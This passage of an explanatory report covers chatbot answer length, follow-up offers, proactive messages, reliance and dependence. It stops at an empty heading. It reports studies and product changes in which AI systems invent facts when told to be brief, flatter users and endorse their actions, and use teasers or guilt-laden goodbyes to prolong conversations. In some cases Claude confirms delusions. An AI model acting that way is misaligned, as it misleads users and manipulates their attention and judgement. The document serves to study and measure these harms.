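There was strong evidence that longer explanations raised confidence. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times more likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect than if they didn't. The Bayes factor doesn't show how large the effect is. The models are now old, and most participants lacked the expertise to check the explanations. A plumber reading a long answer about a boiler might well spot a step that makes no sense, but couldn't do so if the answer were one line long.

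*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a smaller study, found a similar gap between confidence and performance. Its 28 participants tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study compared explanations with no explanations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length, but it suggests that explanations can make people feel much better informed than they are.

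Brief statements of uncertainty helped people more than extra length did. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were much less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure". The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate an assistant that sounds sure only when that confidence is high. In those ratings, people were better at telling which answers to believe. An assistant could match its wording to its confidence as easily in a short answer as in a long one.

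### What short answers leave out

Even if long answers can inflate confidence, shortening them can make them worse. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 leading models on questions in English, French and Spanish, including some based on satirical articles and misleading forum posts. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. No country had such a plan, but one model named Italy and invented a confidential agreement to support its answer.

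The researchers gave each model either a neutral system prompt or one with an instruction to be brief, such as "Answer the question briefly". Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse at resisting misinformation when told to be brief, and the largest drop was 20%. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and the researchers checked a sample of about 100 by hand.

Giskard, the company that developed Phare, sells testing for AI systems and so has an interest in finding faults. Its research and funding partners were Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. Giskard published its code and part of its data, so others can check the result.

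*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's account of the findings, suggests that models need room to point out a false claim, explain the mistake and give the right information. This can't be the whole explanation, because "No country has announced such a plan" corrects the premise in seven words. Perhaps a request for a very short answer works like a blank on a form, and the model fills in a country because the question calls for one. If that is right, training could teach models to correct the premise first, however short the answer. The six models that showed no significant effect are some reason for hope.

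Phare also tested stricter brevity than most users get by default, with some prompts requesting an answer in a few words. An assistant trained to be concise may have learned which information to keep. In the warmth experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, shorter answers explained only a small part of the extra errors. Brevity itself may do less harm than leaving out important information.

"Usually not, if the marks are ordinary wear and tear" is a good short answer to the tenant's question in many places, but it leaves out that the rules depend on where the tenant lives, that there may be a deadline for disputing the deduction, and where the assistant got its information. The first two could change what the tenant does, so they are worth another sentence. Citing a source takes one line and lets the tenant check the rest of the answer. The assistant could omit the headings and any reminder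 that it isn't a lawyer.

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would give more accurate answers with fewer unnecessary "dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Irrelevant warnings in a recipe make it slower to read, and removing them is a matter of style. But some caveats are the only sign that the model might be wrong. Removing "I am not sure" from an answer about a drug dose, for example, changes how much the reader will trust it. The announcement didn't explain how OpenAI told these caveats from the unnecessary ones.

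Users can easily ask for a shorter answer, but if a short answer leaves out something they need, such as the deadline for disputing a deduction, they won't know to ask for it.

### How OpenAI has changed the length of answers

OpenAI has adjusted response length several times and reversed one change within a week. In early June 2025, it released a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, that was meant to improve the length of its responses. On 6 June, it announced that it was restoring the earlier version because its automated monitoring had found an increase in "content flags", presumably labels that software puts on material that might break the company's rules.

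OpenAI didn't specify whether the answers were supposed to get longer or shorter, or what had set off the flags. If the answers got longer, the cause may simply be that each one contained more text that the software could flag. But the retraining may also have changed what the model would write as a side effect, as with the goblin metaphors. In either case, a change to length had an effect that OpenAI evidently hadn't caught before release.

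The monitoring worked, and quickly, but it checked for content that might break the rules. An answer that is too confident or lacks an important caveat doesn't break any rules, so a change that made answers worse in those ways could pass the same check.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* notes that the model was four weeks old and quotes Michelle Pokras, a research lead at OpenAI, who called the previous version "too bullet pilled". Pokras added that the new one was also less sycophantic and more factually accurate.

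This is some evidence that training still pushes models towards length and lists, even at a company that doesn't want them. It could also have been a one-off mistake. OpenAI hasn't published the cause, or how it decided how many bullet points were too many.

Bullet points affect more than how a response looks. They suit a packing list, where the order of the items hardly matters, but they suit advice less well, because a model can list "better pay", "longer commute" and "your mother is ill" without working out how each bears on the others. That step is harder to skip in a paragraph, though a bad paragraph can still omit it.

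### Shorter answers on the cheaper plans

On 29 October 2026, the day it cut most of the style guidance from its Model Spec, OpenAI shortened ChatGPT's answers for some users but not others. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements, records that GPT-6 became more concise and less flattering for signed-out users and those on the Free and Go plans. On the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, the update applied only to the model that ChatGPT can switch to when a subscriber reaches the GPT-6 message limit.

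The announcement gave no reason for the difference between plans. Cost is an obvious possible reason, since longer answers take more computing. OpenAI charges outside developers $5 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Terra, one of its cheaper models. At that price, cutting 300 tokens from an answer saves 0.15 cents, or $1.5 million for every billion answers. This is only a rough estimate, because Terra isn't available in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

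The claim that cost influenced the decision is an inference, and OpenAI's incentives are mixed. Plus and Pro subscribers pay a flat fee, so long answers to them cost OpenAI money too, but subscribers bring in revenue to cover that cost and can cancel if they think the service has got worse. Outside developers pay by the token, so OpenAI earns more from them when a model is wordy, at least until they compare bills. OpenAI seems to expect that they will, because in November it advertised that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol generate fewer output tokens than their predecessors.

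There are other possible explanations for the difference. Free users may ask simpler questions that suit shorter answers, while subscribers may use ChatGPT for reports and code that need longer ones. OpenAI may have wanted to try the change on one group first. The subscribers' model may also have already been less wordy. Each of these would make the difference reasonable, and OpenAI could have checked all of them with data it already has.

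If none of them holds, one group has the worse default. Either the concise answers are better and subscribers are paying for padding, or the longer answers are better and people who can't afford $20 a month get less complete advice about their deposits and medicines. In the second case, this was an alignment decision by the earlier definition, because OpenAI would have put its costs ahead of those users' needs.

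Saving tokens would explain the shorter answers, but it hardly explains the cut in flattery, since "What a great question" is only a few tokens long. Unless the main model on Plus and Pro already flattered people less, OpenAI fixed a known fault only for the users who pay least.

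## Follow-up prompts and proactive suggestions

A follow-up prompt is an offer or question at the end of an answer that invites the user to continue. For example, an assistant might give a tenant who asks about a deposit a sound explanation of wear and tear, then add, "Would you like me to draft a letter to your landlord?" A proactive suggestion is content or a message that the assistant sends when the user hasn't asked for anything. Some of these prompts and suggestions save users money or trouble, while others do little except get them to send another message.

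### Four kinds of prompt

| Kind | Example for the tenant | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Which country is the flat in?" | Would a different reply change the advice? |
| Offer of a next step | "I can draft a letter to the landlord." | Is the answer complete without it, and does it serve what the user came for? |
| Teaser | "One mistake costs many tenants their deposit. Want to know what it is?" | Could the assistant simply have said it? |
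| Unasked message | "Your deadline to dispute the deduction is Friday." | Would the user have asked for this if they had known it was coming? |

Each test is a version of the same question: would the user still want the prompt if they knew why it was there?

Deposit rules differ between countries, so a tenant who knew why the assistant was asking would welcome the clarifying question. They would welcome it less if it came after six paragraphs on the wrong country's law, or if one extra sentence could have covered both cases.

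A follow-up offer can tell people about something they didn't know the assistant could do, but it isn't justified when the assistant adds it out of habit. A user who learned that ChatGPT adds an offer to nearly every answer because offers get replies would probably want fewer of them.

Teasers nearly always fail. PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026) quotes one in which ChatGPT offered to reveal "the one big NYC condo tax deduction many owners miss". Naming the deduction would have taken about as many words as advertising it. The deduction may also not exist. A language model produces text piece by piece, so it can write the teaser before it has identified a deduction. If the user says yes, the model has to produce one, and the promise of something big and little-known makes it more likely to exaggerate.

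An unprompted message has to meet a higher standard than an offer, because it takes some of the user's attention even if they ignore it.

### How ChatGPT's endings changed

In 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT suggested replies that users could click instead of typing. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI adds huge set of ChatGPT updates*, Logan Kilpatrick, the company's first developer advocate, called them very useful for reducing fatigue. By early 2025, the model was writing offers to do more into its answers. *Continuation prompt strategy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes almost every response ending with questions such as "Would you like me to also…" and "Should I map out…"

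Willison published a system prompt, extracted from ChatGPT in April 2025, in which OpenAI told the model to ask a single-sentence follow-up question when natural, and no more than one unless the user wanted more. The same month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to make it, in OpenAI's words, "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". OpenAI withdrew the update four days later because it made the model flatter users, so its effect on proactivity was never tested separately in public.

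OpenAI seems to have tried to stop GPT-5 from ending answers with offers. A system prompt that users extracted in August 2025, which OpenAI has not confirmed, instructed the model to put any necessary clarifying question at the start of an answer. It also banned a list of closing phrases, including "would you like me to" and "if you want, I can". Users kept complaining about closing offers. If the text is genuine, the instructions were too weak to undo what the model had learned in post-training.

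Users also had trouble turning the offers off. In the forum thread *Disable or Customize the "Follow Up" Suggestions*, one person reports that switching off the relevant setting had no effect on the questions at the end of answers. The setting probably controlled the interface's clickable suggestions, not the text the model writes.

In early 2026 the wording softened. The PCWorld columnist had stopped using ChatGPT for some months, partly because of its constant questions, and returned to find offers worded "If you want" and "If you're interested" instead. The columnist had felt compelled to answer the questions, if only with "No, thanks", but found the offers easy to skip. Even so, the columnist accepted them more often than not and suspected some manipulation. For this one person, the softer wording seems to have removed the pressure to reply while making a reply more likely.

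On 16 March 2026, five days after the column appeared, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI wrote in its release note that the update "improves follow-up tone and reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses", and gave as examples of such phrasing "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…".

Of those examples, "You'll never believe" is always a teaser, but "If you want" can introduce either a teaser or an ordinary offer, such as converting a recipe to metric units. A model that has learned to avoid "If you want" could still hold back the tax deduction and hint at it in other words, and it could also stop making useful offers. OpenAI did not publish how often answers ended in teasers before or after the update.

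The next change went beyond wording. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default model in May 2026, avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice. The record shows that OpenAI repeatedly changed this default in response to complaints, but not whether the company ever measured how the endings affected users.

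### What the written rules cover

OpenAI's first Model Spec (May 2024) told models to ask clarifying questions when a request was ambiguous enough to need them. An offer of further help at the end of a finished answer is a matter of style, and OpenAI (2025) mostly left style to guidelines. A user's history can override those guidelines, so if someone has ignored forty offers in a row, ChatGPT should stop making them without being asked.

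OpenAI's commitment not to optimise for time on site that doesn't benefit the user applies more directly. A teaser plainly adds that kind of time, because the user spends an extra turn getting something the assistant could have already given them. However, the commitment only restricts what the company aims for, and a training process that rewards answers people like could produce teasers without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

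Anthropic's published system prompts for its Claude apps have addressed closing questions since at least October 2024. That month's prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet allowed at most one follow-up question per response in conversational contexts and said Claude didn't always need to ask one. By early 2026, Anthropic's prompts also told Claude never to ask people to keep talking to it or to express a wish that they would. That rule covers emotional appeals well, but it less clearly covers an offer to show someone five advanced workflows, which doesn't mention the conversation.

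### Assistants that send the first message

ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI launched in September 2025 for Pro subscribers, did research overnight and presented the results as cards in the morning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* explains that the feature chose topics from a user's memories, past chats and reactions to earlier cards, plus news and trends. Someone who had asked about an urban garden might get advice on tomato varieties. Pulse couldn't run without memory. eWeek's *ChatGPT Can Now Deliver Custom Daily Updates* reports that Pulse was off by default, and users had to give separate permission before it could read their Gmail or Google Calendar.

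The main limits on ChatGPT Pulse were that it ran once a day and that its cards disappeared after a day unless the user saved them or opened a conversation about them. It is harder to spend a whole evening on a finite set of cards than on an endless feed. But OpenAI deliberately included "adjacent content" that users hadn't asked about, much as social networks do. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* warned that suggestions could be unhelpful, such as tips for a project the user had already finished.

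OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it was retiring Pulse. It said it had learned that proactive features work best when they are personal, lead to action and let the user steer. It moved the daily briefing into scheduled tasks, which users set up by telling ChatGPT what they want and when. These tasks can run at most once an hour and may pause automatically if left unattended. A task that monitors something should notify the user only when it finds something worth reporting.

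Users have more control when they ask for a briefing than when they get one automatically, but how much more depends on the request. OpenAI suggests asking for daily suggestions "that I might find useful or interesting", which leaves nearly all the selection to ChatGPT, as Pulse did.

In September, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working between conversations and that users can name and talk to. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes them as fuzzy, colourful characters that each have their own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. A user must create a dot and decide what it may do by itself, and it asks for approval before sensitive actions. Since late October, some American Pro subscribers have also been able to turn on texting. OpenAI says the dot will then send updates that "may be relevant" without being asked.

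When dots launched on 29 September, they were off by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organisations. On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that they were now on by default for Enterprise and available to Plus subscribers worldwide. An employee may therefore have access to a dot because no administrator turned dots off.

Google's closest equivalent is Daily Brief, a Gemini app feature introduced in May 2026 and made free on 8 September (Li, 2026, *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*). It draws on the user's calendar and Gemini chats (Hawkins, 2026, *Google Just Made This Premium Gemini Feature Free For Everyone*). Once a day, it sends a digest of tasks, emails and other information (Gangwar, 2026, *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users*). Like Pulse, it arrives at a predictable time, which makes it less intrusive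 than an unexpected message.

In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked documents from a contractor helping Meta train customisable chatbots to message users unprompted and refer to earlier conversations. A bot could send a follow-up only if the user had started a chat and sent at least five messages within 14 days, and it had to stop if the user didn't answer the first follow-up. In one sample message, a bot with a film-music persona said it hoped the user was having a "harmonious day" and asked about new favourite soundtracks.

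The limit of one unanswered message is a good rule, and stricter than the one many shops follow for their emails. But sending a chatbot five messages is weak evidence that someone wants to hear from it again. The documents also listed re-engagement and user retention as aims. Retention is a business measure, and users might well find the soundtrack question less appealing if they knew it was meant to improve retention.

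### What happens when people say goodbye

The clearest evidence that a prompt can prolong a conversation without pleasing the user comes from companion apps, whose chatbots play friends or romantic partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 replies to users' goodbyes from six popular apps. About two in five replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss by leaving, or writing as though they couldn't leave. One app, Flourish, used none, so companion apps don't have to use these tactics.

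The researchers then ran experiments in which 3,300 American adults chatted with a companion and said goodbye. The companion replied with a randomly assigned farewell, either neutral or manipulative. The most effective manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The effect is less dramatic than that multiple suggests, because people mostly leave after a neutral farewell, but the random assignment shows that the farewells caused the difference.

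People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. Some of the extra messages were presumably objections to the reply. A company that looked only at message counts would have recorded these conversations as a success.

Participants also thought worse of apps that used the tactics, and were more inclined to stop using those apps and to warn others. These reactions were strongest when the wording was needy or coercive, which is easy to recognise. A hint about something interesting is less likely to put people off, so companies have less reason to avoid it. It is also the tactic most like ChatGPT's old teasers.

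We can't apply the figure of 14 to ChatGPT, because a companion app sells a relationship and these messages came as the user was trying to leave. An offer at the end of a tax answer comes earlier and carries less emotion. In both cases, though, longer conversations aren't evidence of happier users.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests ordinary language models for six manipulative behaviors, including one it calls user retention. Fourteen models answered the benchmark's 660 prompts, and other language models judged the answers. User retention was common in all 14 and reached 97% of conversations with Meta's Llama 3 70B.

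DarkBench counts an answer as user retention when the model tries to create a sense of friendship with the user, especially one that a program can't honestly offer. Many of its prompts invite this by asking for companionship. The category's name is misleading here because the 97% measures how readily Llama 3 acts as a friend when asked, not whether anyone stayed longer. A model that ended every answer with a teaser could still score zero.

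### Why people might want more initiative

Supporters of proactive assistants argue that people can't request help they don't know exists. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) lists not knowing how to prompt among the biggest obstacles for new users. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo writes that most people have used only a fraction of what the models can do, and that Pulse could help them even when they don't "think – or know how – to ask". She compares it to the personal assistants that wealthy people have always had. Someone with such an assistant doesn't need to remember to ask whether their passport is about to expire.

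This argument is strong because a tenant who has never heard of the deadline could lose the deposit even if the assistant answers every question well. OpenAI describes a dot that detects an unexpected rise in an internet bill, and one that finds a recently bought television on sale for $300 less and prepares a refund request. ChatGPT's credit-monitoring feature can alert users to a new account in their name, which may be the first sign of identity theft.

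The argument supports warnings and specific offers much better than it supports teasers, because a person who doesn't know about a tax deduction needs to hear what it is.

It also doesn't settle how often an assistant should speak up. Platformer, a technology newsletter, accepted that assistants would eventually be more than a box to type in, but asked how often anyone wants to be tapped on the shoulder. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, had given a method for answering this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Software should act when the expected benefit to the user exceeds the expected cost of bothering them. In a simple version, suppose that a message has a probability *p* of being useful, that a useful one is worth *B* to the user, and that a useless one costs them *C* in attention and annoyance. The software should send it when

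*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

A proactive message is worth sending when its expected benefit to the user exceeds the expected annoyance. If a useless message is as bad for the user as losing $1, an alert about a $300 refund is worth sending even with a 1 in 300 chance of being right, while a tip worth $2 needs to be right more than a third of the time. Repeated useless alerts do further harm, because people stop reading them and may then miss an important one, such as a deadline reminder. A company that counts the user's return visit itself as a benefit will send more messages than this rule allows.

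### Experiments on initiative

An assistant's questions can improve results and save time. The usual training methods score a single answer, which favours answering at once over asking what the user needs. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead used a second model to play the user, continued each conversation for several turns, and scored an early reply by how the conversation turned out, including how much effort it took. In a trial with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

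Ideally, useful initiative would produce that combination. But the questions mostly helped the assistant find out what people wanted, so the result supports clarifying questions and provides little evidence about offers made after the work is finished.

Interruptions have a more mixed record. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu et al., 2025) tested three versions of a coding assistant with 18 programmers. One version waited for requests, and the other two offered help unprompted. The proactive versions made the programmers more efficient but also disrupted their work, though less so when the assistant showed what it was doing and which part of the code its help concerned. The study is too small to estimate the size of these effects precisely, but it suggests that the timing and presentation of help matter as well as its content.

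No published experiment appears to have turned ChatGPT's closing offers on for some users and off for others. OpenAI could easily run one, since it already compares model versions with A/B tests. Messages per conversation would be the obvious measure but the least informative one, because useful offers and teasers both increase it.

A better trial would measure how well offers help users complete their tasks. If offers are useful, people who get them should finish more of what they came to do, or finish it in fewer messages, and should be less likely to return a week later with the same problem. If offers only lengthen the session, people will send more messages without being better off. It would also help to ask users the next day, when curiosity has worn off, whether the extra exchange was worth their time.

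To test teasers more simply, OpenAI could take answers that end by promising a piece of information and show half of the users a version that includes it. If those users are at least as satisfied and do equally well with one fewer message, withholding the information did not benefit users.

Evaluating unprompted messages requires counting false alarms, which companies rarely publish, as well as the successes they advertise. A company could also test whether people would miss the messages by pausing a daily briefing for a random group of users, telling them it had done so, and counting how many switched it back on.

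## Reliance and how it is measured

If a company paused a daily briefing and counted how many people switched it back on, it would learn how many wanted it, but not whether they were right to act on its contents (reliance) or could have managed without it (dependence). Reliance and dependence are easy to confuse when the only evidence is a record of how much people use a product.

### Reliance, overreliance and dependence

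The vocabulary for reliance comes from research on autopilots and other automation. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on a machine too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it when it would help. They called it abuse when designers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people who work with the machine. In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, where people's trust matches what the machine can do.

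People rely on an assistant when they act on its output. Their reliance is appropriate when it matches the quality of the output, and it becomes overreliance when they rely on the output more than its quality warrants. Suppose Ana and Ben each ask an assistant 100 questions, and the assistant gets 80 right and 20 wrong.

| | Advice right (80) | Advice wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | Appropriate: Ana 78, Ben 64 | Overreliance: Ana 2, Ben 16 |
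| Not followed | Underreliance: Ana 2, Ben 16 | Appropriate: Ana 18, Ben 4 |

Ana and Ben use the assistant equally often and each follows its advice 80 times, so their usage logs look the same. But Ana acts on bad advice twice and Ben 16 times, because Ben follows four answers in five whether they are right or wrong. A general warning to trust the assistant less wouldn't help him much. If he followed only half of the answers, good and bad alike, he would act on 10 bad ones instead of 16, but he would reject 40 good ones instead of 16.

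To measure overreliance, researchers need many cases with known correct answers. A single mistake doesn't prove it, since a sensible patient will sometimes follow a good doctor who turns out to be wrong. The experiments on explanation length used trivia questions, so they could check people's confidence against the correct answers. A question like "Should I quit my job?" has no known correct answer, so studies of personal advice have to use substitutes, such as the verdict of an online forum or signs of regret.

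Dependence is a need for the assistant that the user finds hard to give up or that displaces other help and company. It is distinct from how well the user judges the assistant's answers. Someone could judge every answer well and still be unable to choose dinner without asking, while someone who judges them poorly might delete the app and not miss it.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab measured dependence. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of conversation. People talked about whatever they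 liked, about a set personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, or about a set impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence. Emotional dependence meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being separated from it. Most participants were barely dependent, and the average dependence score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

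For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. The coefficients for dependence were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one. These advantages faded as daily use rose, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text.

Participants who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than those who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. These findings complicate the assumption that emotional conversations are risky and impersonal ones, such as a chat about history, are safe.

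The comparisons between voice and text are less clean than random assignment would normally make them. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice, so the voice probably made them stay longer. Holding daily time constant therefore removes from the estimate any harm that a voice does by keeping people talking. The voices also had their own system prompts, which changed what ChatGPT said as well as how it sounded, while the text group got ChatGPT's normal behaviour.

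Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but the trial doesn't show that heavy use caused this. Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and the topic, while participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start of the trial, but that can't account for changes that happen later. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain why loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all conditions.

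In a companion study, Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT used software to search more than three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Very heavy users again showed more signs of dependence, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. As with human-like personas, averages may hide large effects on a few people. But the study can't establish cause and effect, because these users also chose how much to talk.

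### What flattering advice does to people

To find out what an assistant's behaviour causes, researchers have to assign which behaviour each participant sees. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for sycophancy in three experiments on 2,405 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They had first tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

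In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where a Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the other experiment, they recalled a real dispute of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

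| Experiment | People | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, as one would hope, since they knew more about the dispute than the chatbot did, but an effect of one point on a seven-point scale is still large after one conversation. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

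Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it shifted their judgement just as much.

Whether the endorsement was warm or machine-like didn't significantly change their judgement of the dispute either. Friendly wording may therefore be fairly harmless in itself, and a warm persona becomes a danger when training a model to be warm also makes it agree more, as it did in the warmth experiments.

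The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. In the imagined disputes, if the forum was right, a person who followed the flattering reply was overrelying, while a person who followed the critical one was relying appropriately. The differences in the table combine both effects, so they overstate the harm of flattery compared with saying nothing. In the real disputes, some participants may have been in the right.

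In the three-week main trial of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to have no AI. By the end, those who used the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. People with the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70).

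However, people in the sycophantic group didn't spend less time with others, become less humble about their opinions, or become significantly more inclined to think themselves better than average. But they now judged friends, who have to be told the background and sometimes disagree, against a different standard. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for about two-fifths of the drop in satisfaction.

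These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. They also chose topics where approval might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so a month of ordinary questions would probably have a smaller effect. On the other hand, ordinary GPT-4o was too agreeable to serve as the neutral version, so they had to remove the validating phrases from its answers in a second step.

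### When advice outweighs flattery

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that advice from a language model moved people's choices away from their initial leanings on average, even though the model favoured considerations on the user's side. Most experts surveyed beforehand had predicted the opposite. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this shift.

A simple model in the paper explains how this can happen. Take two people who lean opposite ways, with a gap of Δμ between their choices. Each gives the AI's advice a weight *w*. The AI shifts its advice towards each person's own side by β, and each person expects a shift of β̂ and discounts it. Advice then changes the gap between them by

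−*w*Δμ + 2*w*(β − β̂).

Suppose two people are 20 points apart and each gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.3. If both correctly allow for the flattery, the gap shrinks by 6 points. If the AI shifts its advice 5 points toward each person's view and neither expects it, the gap shrinks by only 3. The AI would have to shift its advice by more than 10 points, unnoticed, to drive them further apart.

The result depends on the advice containing information as well as flattery. A reply that only endorses what someone did contains very little information. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a sampling problem. On that view, the worst case is an assistant that selects evidence to suit what the user already believes. Each new piece of evidence then makes the user more certain without bringing them closer to the truth.

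A team at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy is studying how much flattery from an AI is too much, and for whom, according to LaMontagne in *AI Sycophancy*. The team separates numerical sycophancy, where the model moves its answer towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which is praise and reassurance. It plans to adjust both kinds in the AI's answers, separately vary how people interact with the AI, and measure how good their decisions are. One idea is that encouragement might help a nervous new employee use good advice they would otherwise ignore, which would reduce underreliance. LaMontagne reports no results, so for now this is a reasonable hypothesis.

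### Lost judgement in real conversations

In experiments, researchers choose the topics and models. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.

The study counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS is no more disempowered. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment.

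One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for distorting the user's beliefs, taking over their value judgements and taking over their actions. For actions, a user who asks "should I send this now?" is rated mild, and one who hands over many decisions in different parts of life is rated severe. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose test because there are only four levels, so a rater who called every conversation "mild" would be more than one level off only on the severe ones.

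Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. The risk was also concentrated in certain topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

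In a smaller number of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the potential had become real. People sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me". Such cases made up 0.018% of conversations. Another 0.048% contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and most of those users expressed no regret. Both figures are probably too low, because people don't usually return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

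The researchers rated dependence separately. In one group of conversations, users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. In about a quarter of 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. Claude may have displaced those sources in some cases, but in others people presumably turned to Claude because they had nobody else.

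Users tended to approve of the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up clicks than average. Ratings fell well below average only where people had acted on the advice in ways they seemed to regret. Ratings stayed above average where people had come to believe something false, perhaps because they hadn't noticed.

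Moderate and severe cases also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The increase followed the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed too. Because the study looked at single conversations and didn't vary Claude's behavior, its results don't show whether memory, persona or another default caused any of these patterns.

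### Trials of persona and memory

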